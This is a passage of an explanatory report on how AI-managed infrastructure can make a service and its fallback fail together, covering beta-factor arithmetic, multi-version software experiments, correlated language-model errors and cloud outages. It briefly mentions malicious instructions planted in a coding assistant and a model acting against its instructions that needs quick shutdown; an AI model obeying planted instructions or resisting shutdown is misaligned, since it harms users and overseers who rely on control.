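# AI-managed infrastructure as a shared point of failure for backups

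## What makes a backup useful, and what defeats it?

A hospital takes its electricity from the public grid and keeps diesel generators for when the grid fails. The generators are a fallback, which is a second way of delivering an essential service when the normal way fails. Power grids, food distribution and emergency services also depend on fallbacks, and the people who run them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast, advise operators and, in some places, control equipment. AI may make each system more dependable, but a single fault in one model or one supplier's software may also disable the normal system and its fallback together. Engineers have studied failures of this kind for about fifty years, mostly in nuclear plants and without considering AI, and their definitions and arithmetic apply to AI as well.

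Redundancy means having more than one component or system able to do the same job. Suppose a hospital's grid power is down on one day in a thousand and its backup generator fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of the other, we can multiply these rates and find that the hospital loses both power sources on one day in a hundred thousand. In general, the chance of losing both is the chance that the grid fails times the chance that the generator fails *given that the grid has failed*. A planner can use the generator's everyday failure rate for the second number only if the failures are independent.

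A failure rate of one in a hundred is realistic for backup generators. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, found that emergency diesel generators fail to start 0.9 to 1.0% of the time when well maintained and up to 2% when badly maintained. They also cite a US government figure that these generators provide 85% of the backup power for critical infrastructure. They criticize planners for too often treating generators as perfectly reliable and worrying only about fuel.

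### Two hospitals in one storm

When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in October 2012, NYU Langone Medical Center and Bellevue Hospital lost both grid and backup power, and staff had to evacuate nearly 1,000 patients. CBS News' *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?* reports that both hospitals had prepared for floods by putting their generators on high floors, but had left other parts of the backup system, such as fuel pumps and tanks, in basements a block from the East River. At Bellevue, an estimated 17 million gallons of water came in and the fuel feed stopped. National Guard troops carried fuel up to the generators for two days before the city decided to evacuate the building.

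NYU Langone's new flood-resistant pump house stayed dry. But water broke into the underground vault that held the fuel tank, and sensors there automatically shut off the pumps, according to ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement*. Staff got the pumps running again after about an hour, but part of the hospital stayed dark because some of the circuits that distribute generator power were also in the basement.

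In the 2003 blackout, CBS News recalled, generators at several New York hospitals malfunctioned, overheated or ran out of fuel. The equipment wasn't up to the job, so the stricter testing that a mayoral task force proposed suited the problem. Stricter testing would have done little in 2012, when the hospitals' generators could run but floodwater reached what they depended on.

A backup is useful to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the main system. The usual approach is diversity, which means doing the same job with different designs, suppliers or physical principles so that one flaw can't disable every system. But diversity doesn't guarantee independence. One storm stopped both the diesel engine and the city grid, although they are very different machines.

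### Common causes, common modes and cascades

A backup can fail along with the system it backs up in several ways. Suppose a household keeps a second car in case the first won't start. If a freezing night flattens both batteries, that is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes both systems fail in the same way. If the cold flattens the petrol car's battery and thickens the diesel car's fuel, that is still a common-cause failure because the cold stopped both cars, but the faults differ, and a spare battery would get only one of them moving. If the cold stops only the first car and its owner drains the second car's battery trying to jump-start it, that is a cascading failure, in which the failure of one system overloads or disables the next.

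Writers don't always use these terms this strictly. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen note that "common-cause failure" still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. They treat common-mode failures as a subcategory of common-cause failures, as the car example does. Older regulatory texts often use the two terms interchangeably.

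Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into two parts, a distinction more useful than the labels. The root cause is whatever sets the failure off, and the coupling factor is the property that exposes several systems to it. Their examples of coupling factors include shared design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. In Manhattan, the root cause was the water and the coupling factor was the basement. Sturdier components and better testing reduce root causes, which helps against every kind of failure. Separation and diversity, which the hospitals lacked, reduce the coupling. A learned model that managed both a service and its fallback would be a new coupling factor, similar to shared software.

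Nuclear regulators have written this reasoning into law. US design rules for reactors require engineers to use, as far as practical, "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation" to keep one event from disabling redundant safety channels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended the idea to computers in 1993. If a shared fault in digital controls could disable a safety function, the operator must provide a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one, and document why it expects the fault not to affect that backup. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computer.

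### The beta factor

K. N. Fleming put a number on shared failure in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call his model perhaps the most commonly used across industries. The beta factor (β) is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. Take two identical generators, each of which fails on demand with probability q. A fraction β of those failures comes from a shared cause and stops both machines. The remainder, (1 − β)q, strikes each machine separately. The hospital loses both if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures happen to coincide:

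P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 0.01 and β is 0, the first term vanishes and the pair fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If β is 0.1 instead, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, for a total of 0.00108, or about 1 in 930. The pair then fails about eleven times as often as it would with full independence, even though nine failures in ten are still separate.

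| β | Two generators both fail | Three generators all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 330 |

*Each generator fails on demand with probability 0.01; figures follow from the basic beta-factor model, with rounding.*

Even at β = 0.01, the two terms are about equal, and the pair is twice as likely to fail as it would be if the machines failed independently. The shared term becomes the larger one roughly when β exceeds q, so the more reliable the machines are, the smaller the β at which shared failures dominate.

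Shared causes add relatively little risk when the individual machines are unreliable. A generator has to keep running after it starts, and *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a 2020 paper, put the chance that a single well-maintained machine lasts through a two-week grid outage at only 80%. If q is 0.2, an independent pair fails 1 time in 25 and a pair with β = 0.1 fails about 1 time in 19. If an AI model makes each individual system more reliable, shared causes account for a larger part of the remaining risk.

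Adding a third generator of the same type helps little, as the right-hand column of the table shows. In the basic model, a shared cause stops every unit, however many there are, so the term βq stays the same. Only the term for separate failures shrinks, from a square to a cube. At β = 0.1, the third generator lowers the chance of total failure from 1 in 930 to 1 in 1,000, whereas it would make total failure a hundred times less likely if the generators failed independently.

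That estimate is a little too pessimistic, because real shared causes often stop only some of the units. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a refinement by Per Hokstad in which a shared cause that has already stopped two units stops the third only half the time, a figure based on expert judgement. Three generators then fail together about 1 time in 2,000. With six, Hokstad's correction factor falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the chance drops to about 1 in 6,700. Six similar generators would still be more likely to fail together than two independent ones.

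The formula also slightly underestimates how often the independent pair fails. A standby generator can break without anyone noticing until the next test, so two generators on the same test schedule are both most likely to be dead just before a test. The shared schedule therefore makes their failures somewhat dependent. Rausand and Lundteigen give a fuller version that averages over the interval between tests, in which a pair with β = 0 fails 1 time in 7,500 instead of 1 in 10,000.

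A larger limitation is that the model is meant for identical units. Engineers can apply it to unlike units by using an average failure rate, but the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. When a service and its fallback are as different as an ambulance service's dispatch software and its paper forms, it is safer to take β literally, as the share of the service's failures that also disable the fallback, and to use the formula to see how β and q trade off, not to make forecasts.

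### Where the estimates come from

Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists or failure records. Humphreys's 1987 checklist has eight headings, including procedures, physical separation, similarity of design, training and testing. An assessor marks the system on each from "a" (worst) to "e" (best). The resulting β ranges from about 0.001, if every mark is the best, to 0.30, if every mark is the worst. Procedures carry the most weight, more than separation and much more than similarity.

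The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has a longer checklist of 37 questions, which gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the controllers that make the decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches at the end of the chain. The β of 0.1, or 10%, in the worked example is at the pessimistic end of ordinary engineering practice. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous even to designers, that the scores are unexplained, and that an operator who improves on one or two points sees no change in the result.

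Shared failures are so rare that failure records contain few to count. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) use a US nuclear database with 164 common-cause events from 2006 to 2020. Of these, 53 were instruments whose settings had drifted out of tolerance, which may not be failures. Analysts then divide the events by component type, failure mode and cause, until many categories contain almost no events and the estimates for them mostly repeat the analyst's starting assumption. About a quarter of the entries in the cause-by-cause dataset have an error factor above 20, which means, roughly, that the true value could plausibly be twenty times higher or lower than the central estimate. Wishart and colleagues would regard such a parameter as undetermined and drop it.

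In the same data, about 2% of the failure events in a pair of components disable both, averaged over all causes. For failures from extreme environmental stress, meaning a passing condition that loads the equipment harder than its designers expected, the share is about 22%. This tenfold difference rests on only 21 shared events, but it is large enough to take seriously. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should leave such events out of the average and model them as direct consequences of whatever set them off. A β from ordinary years is the wrong one for planning a disaster fallback, because the same event that creates the need for the fallback also makes shared failure more likely.

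All these figures come from physical components, not AI systems. The method is hard to apply even to conventional software. In 2022, NRC staff still listed the treatment of reliability and beta factors for digital controls as an open question. They also listed whether anyone can assess the risk of shared failure without first knowing, with high confidence, how reliable the software is. By then the agency had been requiring diverse backups for such controls for nearly thirty years, without a settled way to determine how much independence the diversity provided.

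### Where AI sits in the control of infrastructure

Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. A system is AI-managed when its operators run it with a learned model, which is software that derives its behaviour from data. Operators may allow the model only to forecast, for example, how much power a city will need at six o'clock. They may also let it recommend that an operator start a reserve plant at five, or let it start the plant itself.

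The most authoritative public overview of these uses is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It follows the Purdue model, a standard way of arranging industrial computers in layers, from the devices connected to the physical process up to the company's office networks.

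| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use | Degree of AI management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models | None |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state | Forecasting, some acting |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Forecasting |
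| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predictive maintenance; advice to operators | Forecasting, recommending |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; analysis of operational data for threats and anomalies | All three, mostly away from the equipment |

*The examples are those of CISA and its partners, condensed; the right-hand column is an interpretation of them.*

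Predictive models, mostly small and built for narrow tasks, typically sit in levels 0 to 3, closest to the breakers and valves. Language models, the general-purpose technology behind chatbots, typically sit in levels 4 and 5, mostly in the office, perhaps working on data that the operator has exported from the control network. The table lists "established and potential" uses, so it doesn't show how many utilities use AI in any of these ways.

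CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to make sure that any AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This advice is not evidence that operators follow it. The agencies also warn that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure, but this is a judgement they don't support with measurements.

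A model can affect β without controlling any equipment. Suppose a hospital uses one predictive model to schedule maintenance for both of its generators, and the model can't detect some kind of wear. Both generators could then have the same worn part when a storm hits.

The same model might easily be worth having. CISA and its partners work through a fictional case in which an operator uses AI to predict failures in an industrial generator and aims to cut downtime by 25%. If q fell by the same proportion, each machine's chance of failing on demand would drop from 0.01 to 0.0075, and with β still at 0.1 the pair would fail about 1 time in 1,260 instead of 1 in 930. But it is doubtful that β would stay at 0.1. Because the larger term in the formula is β multiplied by q, a rise in β can cancel a fall in q, and a utility that measured only the reliability of each machine would miss the rise in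 β. For grids, food distribution and emergency services alike, the question is therefore whether AI management raises β between a service and its fallback by a larger factor than it lowers q.

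## Do separately built programs and AI models fail independently?

An operator who fears that one model could disable both a service and its fallback might buy the two from different suppliers. If the suppliers work separately, their mistakes should be unrelated, and the beta factor between the two systems should be close to zero. Software engineers hoped for the same thing in the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used another pair around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

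### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

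Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level requires, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

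Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on all the same cases. If an operator had installed version 20 as the backup for version 8, β would have been 1 and the backup would have been worthless. With the roles reversed, β would have been about 0.35, because version 20 also failed on 613 cases that version 8 got right. Many other pairs never failed together. An operator could not have identified the good pairs from each program's own failure rate, or from whether the programmers lived 3,000 miles apart.

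The students had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Even the programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same errors as other students.

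### The critics' case

The result annoyed people who were already promoting N-version programming. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes and answers objections, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students.

The critics complained that students had written small programs by a casual process and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing first and that the 200 cases were only an entry check. They added that their programs failed much less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, where the average failure rate was 27%, though the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for their difficulty. The critics' own programs were also small, and their 64-page specification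 fixed so much of the design that programmers had less room to differ.

Avizienis also cited a later UCLA study in which six teams used six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. That does not establish independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. Many of the shared failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for coincident failures. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had repeated the test with 20 new programs and also rejected independence.

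Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on the service. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down when its programs disagree, but an ambulance service still has to send someone.

The critics had a better point about method, which *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) supports. A later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell used a stricter version of Avizienis's process. Three of its programs voting together failed about 13 times less often than a single program, or about 58 times less often if the voter could also correct errors. The gain was only a factor of four in the NASA experiment and about 18 in Knight and Leveson's, where independent failures would have produced a gain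 of more than 600. Careful work helps a good deal, and a second or third version is worth having, but none of these figures would justify multiplying failure rates as if the versions failed independently.

Bishop also suspects that the anti-missile problem was close to a worst case. The program combines many of its conditions with a logical "or", which is true if any one of them is true, so a wrong value for one condition has no effect whenever another is true. Unrelated errors in different versions therefore show up on the same inputs, those where nothing else hides them. This could raise shared failures by a factor of 10 to 100. It can't explain all shared failures, though, because the NASA programs processed motion-sensor readings, which left little scope for hiding errors this way. Those programs failed together because their programmers had misunderstood the same things.

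### Hard cases

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already worked out in 1985 why separate teams should be expected to fail together. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task. For any particular input, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program gets it wrong. An easy input has a small θ and a hard one a large θ. If two teams work separately, the chance that both get a given input wrong is θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives

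P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any real task some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than independent programs would, however strictly the teams are kept apart.

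Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.005. Each program then fails on just under 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10,100 inputs. But about half of each program's failures occur on hard inputs, where the other program has a 50% chance of failing too. The two therefore fail together about once in 400 inputs, 25 times as often. The beta factor, β, is about 0.25, because about a quarter of one program's failures are also failures of the other. The second program still removes three quarters of the failures, but a planner who assumed independence would have expected it to remove 99%.

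Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover teams that deliberately use different methods, and so may struggle with different inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. This covariance can be negative. If the two methods in the example each have their own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap, the programs fail together less often than independence predicts.

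| Two programs that each fail on about 1% of inputs | Both fail on the same input | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,100 | Same |
| Same hard inputs (Eckhardt and Lee) | 1 in 400 | 25 times as often |
| Different hard inputs (Littlewood and Miller) | 1 in 13,400 | Three quarters as often |

*The figures follow from the example in the text, with rounding.*

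There is some evidence that the last row can happen. In a follow-up to an experiment with reactor protection software, Bishop and colleagues switched individual faults on and off in separately written programs and counted how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than chance would predict. In these pairs, one fault could only wrongly change an output to 1 and the other could only wrongly change it to 0, so at least one program was always right. But most of the pairs that failed together unusually often traced back to the written requirements.

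Separately built programs can share faults because every team starts from the same requirements. In a German experiment that Bishop reviews, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Ordinary testing is good at catching the mistakes that one team makes alone, and acceptance testing removed most of the other faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained were specification faults. If the requirements for a flood-warning system assume that the river never rises above a certain height, two suppliers can implement them perfectly and both systems can still fail when it does. Bishop advises considering diversity at a higher level, with a second system that serves the same purpose by doing a different job. The nuclear rules on diverse backups also favour this approach.

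### Why testing can't settle it

Testing two systems together to see whether they fail independently takes too long if they rarely fail. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give an example with three versions of a program. Each fails once in 10,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no shared failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate that the system fails about 3 times in 100 million hours, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

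Experiments can reveal dependent failures in programs that fail fairly often, but they can't establish that programs fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible amount of testing could justify the extremely low failure rates that aircraft and reactors need. Most infrastructure has less strict targets, but the failures that matter most for a fallback occur in rare emergencies, which a test period is likely to miss.

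### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models make enough errors that researchers can count the shared ones directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

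These percentages measure how often a joint failure is also a common-mode failure, with both models wrong in the same way. They are not beta factors, because they leave out every question that only one model got wrong. They therefore don't measure how often a second model would have been right when the first was wrong. Whether the wrong answers match matters a great deal if one model checks another, since two matching wrong answers look like confirmation. It matters less if the second model is a fallback, because two different wrong answers also leave the operator without a working system.

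Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made the same errors more often. Choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different errors, however. Kim and colleagues found one Google model and one from a company called Writer that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no published connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared companies and, where the data recorded it, shared architecture. Part of this similarity may be harmless, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and accurate models may choose those more often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

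*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both question sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a preliminary check, harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Difficulty may still explain why models share errors at all.

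If this holds for infrastructure, an operator who buys the best model for the main system and the second best for the fallback would lower each system's failure rate, q, but also raise β.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere, since the chance of 20 separate rejections is about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors. In a related simulation, accuracy mattered more than diversity. Firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models, although these were more alike than a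 random selection.

That is a fair argument for buying the best model for hiring, where a firm cares about its average result. It is weaker for a fallback, which is used only when the main system has failed. A second model that is slightly worse on average but right in those cases is the better purchase.

### Shared errors in forecasts

Forecasting is closer to what AI does in infrastructure than answering multiple-choice questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The questions had already resolved, so some of the answers were probably in the training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and correct,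 but removing them left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" is somewhat stronger than the correlations support. Spiro defines the error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two forecasters chose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions that resolve yes half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. All three models overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

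Even the part of the correlation that comes from the outcome matters in practice. If something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every forecaster misses it, and a second supplier's forecast doesn't help. So an operator needs a fallback that still works when the forecast is wrong.

Handing over to people would not necessarily restore independence either. Spiro compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch and found a similar pattern, with both groups overestimating most on technology. The models may have learned the bias from human writing. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only five categories of question. The human crowd was also far more accurate overall.

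### Can a buyer pick models that fail differently?

If some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, an operator would want to identify them before an emergency. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression, since two texts that share many patterns compress better together than separately. To remove similarity that comes only from using the same characters, they also scrambled the texts and subtracted the similarity that remained.

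They then looked at ten unrelated sets of test questions. Their measure of shared failure is how often both models in a pair give the same wrong answer, out of the times at least one is wrong, corrected for chance. This is closer to a beta factor than the other measures, though it still ignores cases where both models are wrong in different ways. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer errors on all ten sets, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious thing to check, was almost no use by itself for predicting shared errors.

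That correlation is real but modest. On a scale where zero is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Picking dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a system built from such pairs is more reliable.

### From question sets to power grids

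All four AI studies tested language models, mostly on exam-style questions. None of them included the models that forecast a city's electricity demand or the optimisers that decide which power stations should run, so the studies' percentages can't serve as estimates of β for a grid. A demand forecast is a number rather than a choice from a list, and it fails only when its error is large enough to leave the operator short of power. Language models also learn from much the same public text, while a demand forecaster learns from local records and may have less in common with one built for another utility.

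Models from two suppliers serving the *same* utility would probably train on the same demand history and use the same weather forecast. A record cold spell would be rare in both training sets, and if the forecast missed it, both models would miss it too. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to any kind of program, provided some situations are harder than others, so it is reasonable to expect shared failures here, but not to guess how many.

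A utility could make a first estimate of β for its two forecasting models from its own records. It would run both models on the same past days, pick out the days when the main model's error was large enough to cause trouble, and calculate the fraction of those days on which the second model was also badly wrong. The estimate would be least reliable for record-breaking weather, because the records contain so few examples. Littlewood and Miller's result suggests spending the money on a fallback with different hard cases, such as reserve plant that responds to measured changes in the grid and needs no forecast.

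## How can AI management tie separate systems to one point of failure?

A utility could choose two forecasting models with different weaknesses and still lose both at once. The models might run in the same company's data centres, use the same login service or rely on the same weather feed. Using a second supplier removes only some of these shared dependencies.

| What the service and its fallback share | How both can fail | Does a second AI supplier help? |
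|---|---|---|
| An AI supplier | A bad update reaches every customer, or the supplier withdraws the model | Yes, unless the second supplier builds on the same model |
| A cloud, login or network service | Both models still work but nobody can reach them | Only if the second supplier uses different services |
| Data | One wrong file or reading misleads every controller that uses it | No |
| Power and telecoms that themselves need AI | An outage stops the AI that operators would use to end it | No |
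| Recovery tools | The fault disables the tools for finding and repairing it | Only if the second supplier has separate tools |

The best-documented failures of this kind come from ordinary software and networks, not from AI controllers. They are good evidence that links between systems exist and that failures can spread through them, but they provide little evidence about how often AI controllers will fail.

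### One supplier, many customers

When a company hosts a model and rents out access to it, customers don't normally keep their own copies, so a change to the model can reach every customer at about the same time. If a customer uses the model for both a service and that service's fallback, β between those two systems is close to 1 for faults in the hosted model.

The obvious precedent, which did not involve AI, is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The security company sent out a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres used the same software, so they all had trouble on the same day. A standby computer could not take over if it had received the same update.

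A near miss with an AI product followed a year later, according to *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. An attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error in the instructions stopped them from running.

Coding assistants also create a link that a buyer would struggle to see, because two suppliers may write their control programs separately while their programmers use the same assistant. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without a shared assistant, and using one could add more. Measuring how many more would take an experiment like theirs.

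Two services are more likely to depend on the same supplier when a few companies hold most of the market. Mukkamala (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, cites two second-hand figures on this concentration. The three largest cloud providers received roughly 67% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of what businesses use when they connect their software to hosted language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Mukkamala runs a security company, so both have an interest in the subject, and the figures are best treated as rough.

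Suppose two services choose their model suppliers independently, with probabilities equal to these market shares. If the three leading companies split their 88% equally, then

P(same model supplier) ≥ 0.88² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

Unequal shares would raise the number. The same calculation for cloud providers gives at least 0.15. If the choice of model supplier is unrelated to the choice of cloud provider, the services have at least a 37% chance of sharing one or both.

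That isn't an estimate of β, because sharing a supplier only matters when the supplier fails in a way that affects both services. The market shares also describe businesses in general. The small predictive models used close to breakers and valves may run on a utility's own computers, where a failure at a language-model company would not affect them.

### Losing a model that still works

A supplier can withdraw a model that still works perfectly. The supplier may decide the model is unsafe, lose a legal dispute, retire an old version or stop serving a type of customer. Mukkamala mentions a coding startup that had under five days' warning before a provider severely limited its direct use of the provider's models.

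Governments can also force a change of model. Logistics Viewpoints' *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes how Anthropic challenged a US Defense Department assessment that parts of the AI technology stack could be a supply chain risk for government users. If a government acts on such an assessment, its agencies may have to stop using a model that has no technical fault.

Cloud companies run copies of a model in several data centres so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running, but a decision to withdraw the model stops every copy. No repair will bring the model back, so the operator has to find a replacement, connect it to its own systems and test it.

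Suppose that takes 90 days and the supplier gives five days' notice. The fallback would have to run the service for the remaining 85 days. If this happened once in ten years, the normal system would be unavailable about 2.3% of the time, more than eight times the downtime from one day-long outage a year. These numbers are illustrative, but a rare withdrawal can easily matter more than frequent short outages, and staff who can keep a fallback running for a weekend may be unable to do so for three months.

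Long notice periods would help with commercial decisions, but they are a bad idea when a developer suspects that a model is acting against its instructions and needs to switch it off quickly. The pressure on the developer to leave the model on will grow with the number of essential services that depend on it.

An operator can avoid suddenly losing access to a model by keeping a copy on its own computers. The operator then has to maintain that copy and may miss corrections that the supplier makes to the hosted version.

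### Shared services beneath different suppliers

Logistics Viewpoints explains that AI products have layers. Chip makers supply the data centres, cloud companies run them, model developers rent them and other companies build the models into industrial and logistics software. Products from rival companies can therefore depend on the same cloud.

In October 2025 a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud for more than eight hours. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the disruption affected at least one airline, an airport and a telecoms company. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2025) relays a company notice that the fault also degraded location data for emergency calls in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and calling program. A caller would be unlikely to know that this location data depended on Azure.

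Data centres are also physical targets. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. Using two AI suppliers would have offered little protection if both rented space in the same buildings.

Login systems can have the same effect without any damage to the computers behind them. In one incident among Azure's government customers, an unintended automatic change of security keys stopped the gateway for management operations from fetching the rules on who was allowed to use it, according to Microsoft's explanation quoted in The Stack's *microsoft 365 outage redmond does the load balancing shuffle again*.

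Network connections can also fail together. In September 2025, flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines' chief operating officer said the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the problem to two cut fibre-optic cables, which affected the primary and secondary data paths for radar, radio and computers. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA blamed a contractor, L3Harris, for failing to ensure that the redundancy worked.

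### Microsoft's outage of 12–13 November 2026

Traffic to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service, passes through groups of servers called gateways. The company had two gateway systems, which it described as "independent and heterogeneous". ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that many services could move from one to the other if something went wrong, but one of those moves helped cause the outage.

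The trouble began in July, when Microsoft started rolling out a software fix that contained a defect. The defect could make parts of a program queue for the same resource until the whole server stopped responding. It affected machines with more processor cores more severely, but Microsoft had tended to test on weaker ones. The change spread worldwide and ran for more than three months without visible harm.

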